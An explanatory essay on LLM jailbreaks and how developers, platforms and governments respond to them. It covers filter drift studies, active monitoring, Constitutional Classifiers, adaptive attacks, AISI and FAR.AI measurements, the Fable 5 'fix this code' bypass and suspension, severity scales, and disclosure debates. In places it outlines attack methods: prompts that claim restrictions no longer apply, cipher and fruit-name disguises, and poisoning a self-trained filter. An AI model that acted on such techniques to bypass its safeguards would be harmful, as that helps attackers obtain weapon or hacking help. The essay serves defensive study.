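A flaw in the software around a model is easier to fix than one in the model itself. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking and worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Fixing one software flaw can stop such an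 attack even if the model can still be hijacked.

OpenAI also uses regression testing, the software practice of retesting new versions for old faults. The company checks that new models still resist the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. This guards against an old exploit starting to work again, but a reworded version has to be tested separately.

In early May 2026 Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, examined a viral prompt that made ChatGPT produce uncanny pictures. Mindgard reports in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* that changing a word or two of the prompt led to images of torture and sexual abuse. The prompt only told the model that its restrictions no longer applied, without asking for these subjects.

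The story spread and the BBC investigated it. When Mindgard tested again after OpenAI's fix, small changes to the prompt's wording still produced such images. Mindgard guessed that OpenAI had added a fairly simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendency. The prompt and its variants also worked on other companies' models, including Grok. Mindgard reported this to xAI on 12 June, received an automated reply, and published its account on 14 July.

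Mindgard profits from alarm about such failures, and its article advertises its services. The article gives no success rates, number of attempts or explanation from OpenAI, so Mindgard's guess about the classifier is unconfirmed. Its claim that small changes got past the fix is plausible, because the same thing happened with Bing Chat and GPT-3.5. The open-ended prompt also posed an unusual problem because it contained no forbidden request for an input filter to find. A filter that examined the finished image would have had more to detect.

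### How a filter goes out of date

To measure how quickly a filter becomes outdated, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection. The other 3,000, ten for each day, came from a simulation in which JailbreakChat users chose among 76 exploits. The researchers added a different harmful request to each exploit that lacked one, so that a filter couldn't succeed by memorising a few common requests. The harmless prompts came from WildChat.

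Researchers trained a small Llama model as a filter on human-labelled prompts from the first month, then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later.

Having people label new prompts every week to retrain the filter is expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training, in which the filter supplies the labels. People label only the first month of prompts. The filter then marks each of the following week's prompts as a jailbreak or harmless. The researchers treat these labels as correct and train a new filter on everything collected so far. The new filter labels the next week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

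A filter can learn from its own labels when jailbreaks change a little at a time. If someone adds a new opening to a familiar jailbreak, the filter can detect the familiar part and label the whole prompt a jailbreak. The next version, trained on that label, learns to treat the opening as suspicious, so it can still catch a later prompt that keeps the opening but rewrites the rest. If both parts had changed at once, the filter might have labelled the prompt harmless, and the next version would have been trained on that error.

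With the false positive rate held at 0.1 per cent, the unchanged filter missed an average of 4 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period and 5.5 per cent at the end. The self-trained filter missed 0.3 per cent over the whole period. Self-training did as well as retraining with correct labels for every prompt.

The self-trained filter did much worse when people had labelled only one week of prompts. It couldn't get its false positive rate down to 0.1 per cent, and at 0.3 per cent it missed 2.7 per cent of jailbreaks, against 0.2 per cent with correct labels. If the researchers also retrained it only every two months, it did no better than a filter they never retrained. Retraining on only the half of the prompts that the filter was least sure about, to save money, also gave slightly worse results than not retraining at all.

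The 0.3 per cent figure probably overstates how well the filter works. Most of the jailbreaks in the test were repeats of 76 exploits with different payloads, so a filter that had learned one exploit was counted as catching many jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues also left out conversations that build up to a request over several messages, single-purpose jailbreaks, and prompts written by software.

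These trials assume, most importantly, that attackers either don't know about the filter or don't write prompts to get round it. People on a forum do adapt, at least by changing a prompt after a refusal. Someone who knew about the self-training might even submit prompts that the filter misses, so that it learns to treat them as harmless.

### Testing what a prompt does

Self-training fails when a jailbreak looks nothing like earlier ones. For those cases, Piet and colleagues designed active monitoring, which tests whether a prompt works as a universal jailbreak, regardless of its wording.

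Suppose a user pastes in an unfamiliar exploit with a request for a violent threat, and the model writes the threat. Monitoring then takes three steps:

1. A moderation classifier checks the model's reply. If the reply isn't harmful, the process stops there, which keeps the cost down.
2. Another language model separates the exploit from the payload and leaves a blank where the payload was. It did this correctly 95 per cent of the time.
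3. Software fills the blank with ten test payloads, each asking for a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

The different kinds of harm help rule out false alarms. A long story written for one purpose tends to get the same kind of reply whatever fills the blank, so it scores one. An exploit that fails on the small model scores close to zero.

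At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, monitoring caught 95.9 per cent of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, and the self-trained filter caught 99.8 per cent of all jailbreaks. Both did worse, especially the filter, against GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that automatically search for text that makes a model comply. Neither kind of attack appeared in the training data. Among the attacks that got harmful replies, monitoring caught 79 per cent of those from GCG and 51 per cent of those from AutoDAN, while the filter caught 14 and 10 per cent.

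Monitoring usually cannot stop the first use of an exploit, because it acts only after a harmful reply. It also misses whatever the moderation classifier misses. Piet and colleagues suggest using monitoring to alert staff to new exploits, which they can add to the filter's training data.

### A million prompts a day

A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent can still block many harmless prompts. If a chatbot receives a million prompts a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, the filter will block about 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones.

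| | Unchanged filter | Self-trained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 40 | 3 |
| Attacks blocked | 960 | 997 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 999 | 999 |
| Harmless share of all blocks | 51% | 50% |

Self-training cuts the missed attacks from 40 to 3, but about half of all blocks still fall on people who did nothing wrong. This happens because harmless prompts so greatly outnumber attacks. If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, the harmless share of all blocks is

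(1 − π) × FPR / [(1 − π) × FPR + π × (1 − FNR)]

Active monitoring has a false positive rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, the filter would block 9,990 harmless prompts a day while catching 998 attacks, so 91 per cent of its blocks would be mistakes. That makes active monitoring unsuitable for blocking prompts automatically.

The share of blocks that are mistakes also depends heavily on the assumed number of attacks. While checking their set of harmless prompts, Piet and colleagues found that 54 of about 19,700 from WildChat, or 0.27 per cent, were jailbreaks. With that share of attacks and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, only about 27 per cent of the blocks would be mistakes. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because 0.1 per cent of 19,650 harmless prompts is only about 20 prompts, a small number from which to estimate a rate.

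One mistaken block in a thousand prompts is tolerable for an ordinary user, because somebody who sends 20 prompts a day would be blocked by mistake about once every seven weeks. Some users will see more of these mistakes than others, though. The moderation classifier used in active monitoring sometimes reacted to words such as "wound" and "abuse", which a nurse or a crime novelist would use far more often than most people.

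The gain against attackers also depends on whether they try again. If every attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of getting past the filter, an attacker would need about 17 attempts for an even chance of success. At 0.3 per cent, it would take about 231. Most casual users would give up long before that, but the members of a forum or an automated program could make that many attempts quite easily.

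### Learning from one example

Piet and colleagues' filter needed a month of labelled prompts to start with. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues tried to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples of it, a situation closer to the one a developer faces when a new exploit appears on Reddit.

Their method starts with "proliferation", in which a language model writes many variations on the observed jailbreak. The researchers then train a filter on these variations and harmless prompts. After seeing one example of each jailbreaking strategy, their best filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for new prompts that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold for prompts that differed more from the examples. An attack that had worked 30 per cent of the time would work about 0.1 per cent of the time in the first case and 2 per cent in the second.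 Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. Anthropic, which has an interest in showing such defences work, partly funded the research.

This gives developers a reason to read the forums, since a public post supplies the example the method needs. The method helps less against an exploit shared only on a private Discord server. Developers also have to accept that some attacks will succeed before they respond. That may be reasonable for phishing emails, but much less so for instructions that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

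OpenAI now runs a 24-hour programme to investigate and deal with newly found jailbreaks. A developer with many jailbreaks to fix must also decide which to patch first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has produced a common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

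### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic trained filters on attacks that nobody had yet made. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what is forbidden and allowed. The rules might forbid instructions for making a nerve agent but allow an explanation of how nerve agents affect the body. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and software puts them into other forms, such as translations. If Anthropic changes a rule, it can generate new examples and retrain the filters.

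One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut off a harmful answer partway through. The input classifier also checks for attempts to fool the output classifier, such as a request to write the answer in code.

In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also increased the refusal rate for real users' prompts by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24 per cent.

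In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a chatbot protected in this way. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. This was a strong result compared with earlier filters, although a single universal jailbreak, if posted publicly, could let others get past the protection.

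Burges Salmon reports that government testers at CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past the classifiers with ciphers and other disguises, and found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic changed the design in response.

A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates an answer together with the conversation that led to it. If a user tells the model to replace each chemical's name with the name of a fruit, the answer alone might look like a food recipe, but a classifier that also receives the user's instruction has a chance of detecting the trick.

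The newer design also needs less computation. A lightweight check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Some checks reuse numbers that the main model has already computed while producing its answer, so they add little work. Anthropic reports that the design uses 40 times less computation than running the full conversation classifier on everything, and that it refuses 0.05 per cent of real traffic. These are the developer's own figures, but the low refusal rate is easier to believe than a low miss rate, because a company can count its refusals but not the attacks it never noticed.

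### Attackers who know the defence

For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. In a typical automated attack, a program proposes a prompt, measures how close it came to success, revises it and tries again. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together got past every defence they faced.

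The original tests were misleading because they mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, which weren't designed to get past the defences being tested. The same criticism applies to the 0.3 per cent miss rate in JailbreaksOverTime, which Piet and colleagues measured on attackers who weren't trying to beat their filter.

But an adaptive attacker in a study has some advantages over a forum user, including many attempts and sometimes detailed knowledge of the defence. A company can limit attempts by suspending an account after repeated suspicious prompts. This would slow the search for a working prompt, but it wouldn't stop someone with many accounts or a crowd in which each person makes only a few attempts.

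Newer models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, with three other models voting on each apparent success. Fixed disguises almost completely failed on both models. Most of the attacks that still worked kept revising the prompt in response to the model's answers. A user who pastes an old cipher prompt into one of these models is therefore very likely to fail, while someone with software that revises prompts this way has a better chance.

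OpenAI likewise tests Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks and on attackers that adjust over several messages. For indirect injections, it also used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But people had written those attacks for earlier models, so contestants who could work on Astra itself would probably do better.

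### Hours of expert effort

Since determined attackers nearly always find a jailbreak, AISI measures how long it takes them. It reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its best-known comparison, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, is between two leading systems released six months apart. Getting answers to requests about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

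The expert needed only 10 minutes because they could find and use a vulnerability that was already public. The later system required a new universal jailbreak, so patching known exploits seems to have meaningfully increased the effort an attack takes. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. A novice could still easily copy a finished one.

AISI also found that the forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was close in accuracy to the answers of a similar model without safeguards. The "jailbreak tax" that Nikolić and colleagues measured may therefore give little protection against the best attacks.

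Protection varies by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have concentrated their extra filters on a few dangerous subjects, which also tend to have fewer harmless uses that a filter might block by mistake. A chatbot's strong result on biological weapons is therefore not evidence that it will refuse to write a fraudulent email.

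In May 2026, The Star reported that AISI's red team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips from it (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*). AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cybersecurity query that OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

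AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the release of the next model, GPT-5.6, some within hours. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, OpenAI reproduced and dealt with the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

All these times depend on the attacker and their tools, and each covers only one or two systems, so small differences between them mean little. Automation may also make hours of expert effort a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

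FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures cost in dollars. For *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and tried them on four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

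| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok, the random combinations produced 63 of the universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones produced 385. There were only half as many expert-guided attacks, so knowing how to combine public techniques evidently helped a lot.

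FAR.AI's zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with AISI's finding, which was that it could break GPT-5.6 in every round. FAR.AI recombined known techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones, and OpenAI had dealt with AISI's specific attacks before release. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor. Together, the results suggest that a developer can stop most attacks built from public material but can't yet stop skilled people looking for new ones.

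Greater capability alone doesn't seem to provide this protection. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a Gray Swan contest, and found that the scores explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. If one company's chatbot is well defended, someone with a forbidden request may just try another company's.

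Developers cannot rely on any of these patches when they let people download the model. Users can switch off the filters, cheaply train the model not to refuse, and keep using an old copy after the developer releases a safer one.

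## How forums, developers and governments have responded

Developers can patch a chatbot to change how it responds to a shared prompt. Companies that run forums can also stop people from sharing such prompts there, as Reddit and X did in the winter of 2025–26. A government can stop a developer from offering a chatbot at all, as the US government did in June 2026.

### Reddit's ban

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 users according to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site. The forum had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it in 2023. The notice left in its place said only that the community had violated Rule 8, which PiunikaWeb describes as the rule against interfering with the normal use of Reddit. The site also reports a complaint that the forum got no warning.

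The notice gave no further reason. WIRED's investigation of the forum's sexualised images of women may have prompted the ban, since Reddit banned the forum after WIRED had reported some of the posts. This is an inference, though, and Rule 8 is an odd choice for punishing such images. Some people speculated that the forum's prompts might disrupt Reddit's data-sharing agreements with companies such as OpenAI, but this explanation is less likely because there is no evidence for it.

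It is hard to tell where the members went. Within hours of the ban, PiunikaWeb reported that displaced users were filling Discord servers and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It named no servers and gave no numbers. The move to Discord is plausible, because many jailbreaks already appeared there first, but such an early report isn't enough to confirm it.

There doesn't seem to be a count of shared jailbreaks from before and after the ban either, and a count of public posts could mislead. If the forum's members posted 100 jailbreaks a month before the ban and 60 a month on a private server after it, sharing would have fallen by 40 per cent, but a researcher who could read only public forums would see it fall to zero.

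The ban probably affected casual users most, since they could no longer find tested prompts with a quick search. The most persistent posters in Shen and colleagues' records depended less on any one forum, and at least one was active on three Discord servers. Developers also lost an easy source of examples for their filters.

### X's new terms

From 15 January 2026, X's terms of service forbid "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" meant to override safety controls. X can close the accounts of people who break the terms. Prompt engineering usually just means wording a prompt well, so enforcement depends largely on how X judges a user's purpose. PiunikaWeb credits Pliny the Liberator, a jailbreaker who also posts as Pliny the Prompter, with discovering the change.

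X runs a chatbot, Grok, and is also a place where people post prompts. Forbidding users to jailbreak Grok is an ordinary product rule, but forbidding them to post a jailbreak for ChatGPT would restrict what they can publish, and it isn't clear from the reported wording that X's terms go that far. The terms evidently didn't end the practice, since seven months later Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many jailbreakers still chose to publish their findings on X.

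PiunikaWeb said that GitHub was removing jailbreak repositories and that GitHub, Reddit and X appeared to be coordinating. Its only evidence of coordination is that the platforms acted at about the same time. Companies facing the same bad publicity could easily have acted alike without any agreement.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

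Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the prompt was simply "fix this code". It looked like an ordinary programming request, with no invented character or threats. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

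Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed the matter with US officials, and that he was concerned about the most capable models in general, not only Anthropic's.

On Friday 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, three days after Fable 5 became available.

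According to Anthropic, the directive cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, and said they had given it only verbal evidence. The government's technical reasoning is therefore known mostly through the company it acted against. Concern among officials would be understandable, because Anthropic itself ranked Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from users of Fable 5, and one jailbreak could have been a sign that the safeguards had other gaps.

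Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

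Anthropic's first statement did not mention the exploit code, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, does. It reports that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, and names eight of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, while its main product was offline. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted it knew very little about the specifics.

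The Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and ITPro reports that senior officials had clashed with the company over AI regulation and the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. These disputes don't establish why the government acted on Amazon's report.

The precedent set by the directive may matter more to other developers than the motive behind it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. A developer that could check nationality might have kept serving Americans.

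### The new classifier

On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time.

That figure applies to one technique. Anthropic gives no figure for reworded versions, which have got past earlier patches on other chatbots. It admits that the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about Fable 5 being too restrictive when it first came out.

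Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests to leave what it calls a safety margin. A classifier might score every request from 0 to 100 for danger, with nearly all the dangerous ones scoring above 70. Blocking at 70 would miss a dangerous request disguised well enough to score 65. Blocking at 50 would catch it, but would also stop every harmless request between 50 and 70. With the lower threshold, a disguise that takes ten points off a request's score would mostly let through requests that were harmless anyway.

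Anthropic calls this last kind of success a minor jailbreak, and it classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. Its more serious classes are narrow harmful jailbreaks, which get one specific dangerous behaviour out of the model, and universal jailbreaks.

When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is a strange fallback, because Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code in Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, the patch mostly inconvenienced programmers and did little to hinder attackers. The government had a stronger case than Anthropic acknowledged if the tests are wrong.

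Amazon's researchers found this exploit, and it reached the government without anyone posting it on a forum. The case is still relevant to shared jailbreaks because it raised the question of whether bypassing a safeguard is serious in itself or only when the user gains something dangerous. Forum users routinely bypass safeguards in small ways. If any such success could justify withdrawing a model, a Reddit user with a prompt as simple as Amazon's could cause millions of people to lose access to a chatbot.

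### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Security teams have long rated ordinary software flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent, although some organisations had their own scales. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes one from the security company 0DIN that scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 based on how much prohibited content the model gives out.

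Anthropic wanted a different measure, based on what an attacker gains. It worked on a draft with its Glasswing partners and published it shortly after Fable 5's return. The draft's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
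- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can get hold of it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is level 0. Otherwise the four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the developer has no quick way to patch the exploit.

The first score depends on the date. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find it before then would have been very valuable to attackers. SecurityBrief UK explains that the same jailbreak would now be level 0 because existing scanners and models can detect the flaw.

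Amazon's technique also rates level 0 by this method, if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic had just lost a dispute with its government, so it had an obvious interest in a scale under which it would have won, and Techzine was wary of its attempt to write rules for the whole industry. The method is still a sensible way to set priorities, because a developer gains little by rushing to block something any attacker can get elsewhere.

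Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to the help attackers can already get is less satisfactory as a measure of public safety. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the field's security depends greatly on its weakest models. If one company leaves a capable model poorly defended, jailbreaks of other companies' models score zero because they add nothing new. Every developer can then truthfully call jailbreaks of its own models minor, even though attackers can get the help they want from the poorly defended one.

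Anthropic's fourth score is for discoverability. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Posting an exploit on Reddit can therefore raise its severity rating.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company helped write the framework.

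| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Final rating | Level 0 to level 4 | Low to critical |
| Highest score for capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Lowest score for breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target |
| Highest score for ease of discovery | Already public, or as good as public | Anyone can look it up |

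The standard that Anthropic called for exists only in provisional form. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then. Business Standard reports that the Forum will also test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks.

Both scales cover only hacking. They don't cover a prompt that turns a woman's photograph into a sexual image, and they barely cover the role-play prompts that make up much of what people share. The Forum warns that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, since a company's ordinary policies still apply to it.

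### Posting an exploit or reporting it privately

The best argument for posting exploits openly is that developers can ignore private reports. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Mindgard got the same response from xAI the following summer, when it reported prompts that produced violent and sexual images.

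An exploit is harder for a developer to hide once someone has posted it publicly. Other researchers can check whether it works, and other companies can try it on their own models. Without outsiders, the developer alone decides how serious the problem is, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstood testing. Companies may also keep quiet because they fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

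However, anyone can use a posted exploit, including people who could never have found it. Judging by timings from the UK's AI Security Institute, a public exploit can save even an expert several hours. Readers of such posts may include terrorists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them fix weapons, design explosives and plan attacks.

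Waiting for a patch before publishing a jailbreak gives less protection than it does with ordinary software bugs. Once users install the fix for a software bug, publishing the details does them little harm. But a patched jailbreak may work again after a little rewording, or may still work on another company's model.

The case for openness seems stronger for most of what appears on forums. A prompt that makes a chatbot swear does little damage, and discussing it may teach people something. It is hard to see what the public gains from the exact text of a universal jailbreak that produces weapon instructions. People need to know that the exploit exists, which models it affects and how long the developer took to act, but only the developers and a few trusted testers need the prompt itself.

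Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but be allowed to describe their findings in general terms, either once the flaw is fixed or after a set waiting period. Researchers would also be free to tell governments and any other developer whose model is affected. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he knows the problem first-hand but also has a professional interest in how companies treat outside testers.

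Longpre and colleagues had made similar recommendations in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for standard reports of AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to pass each report to everyone it concerns.

Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has taken reports of software security flaws, worked with affected companies on fixes, and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can choose not to take part.

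### What developers accept

Many developers offer bounties, which are payments for reports of security flaws, but most exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the routes open to an outside researcher in August 2026:

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The researcher must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
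| Anthropic | A similar bounty for the same weapons | The same |
| Anthropic | A separate programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, without payment or a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No promise of any action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No promise of a reply |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting flaws.

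The secrecy rules in the weapons bounties are broad. Anthropic's rules cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed, and OpenAI's cover every prompt, finding and message. If an exploit works on both companies' models, it isn't clear whether a researcher who reports it to one company may warn the other. Some people avoid these programmes. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected that OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 would silence participants and leave them no recourse if the company rejected their reports.

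Anthropic's hacking programme for Fable 5 is much more open. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the programme after the suspension. If they are right, the case is evidence that pressure works, but the pressure came from a government acting on a company's report, and the exploit had not been posted publicly.

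Google has argued that bounties are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments partly support both sides, since they blocked attacks that resembled the examples but left the underlying weakness in the model. Even if a full fix takes years, Google would still need to learn about the exploit.

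After the suspension, Anthropic promised to notify US officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let them test new safeguards. It will also join a vulnerability clearinghouse created by a presidential order of 2 June. This gives officials a source other than a competitor's report, but they will still depend on Anthropic to judge which jailbreaks are significant.

### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

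In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator claimed to be withholding a universal jailbreak. Withholding it avoids the main danger of posting, which is that strangers will copy the prompt. But developers can't patch an exploit they haven't seen, and somebody with worse intentions may find the same one.

Nobody can check such a claim without the prompt. Pliny's record makes it believable, and the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested up to December 2025. But Anthropic said in June that none of Fable 5's testers, including the Institute, had found one in that model. A jailbreaker also gains some prestige from claiming a secret exploit, whether or not it works. FAR.AI's June tests don't settle the question, because they used only combinations of public techniques.

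An independent body of the kind Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could fairly easily test whether a claimed jailbreak works. It could try the prompt on a set of forbidden requests, publish the success rate, and send the text only to the companies whose models it works on.
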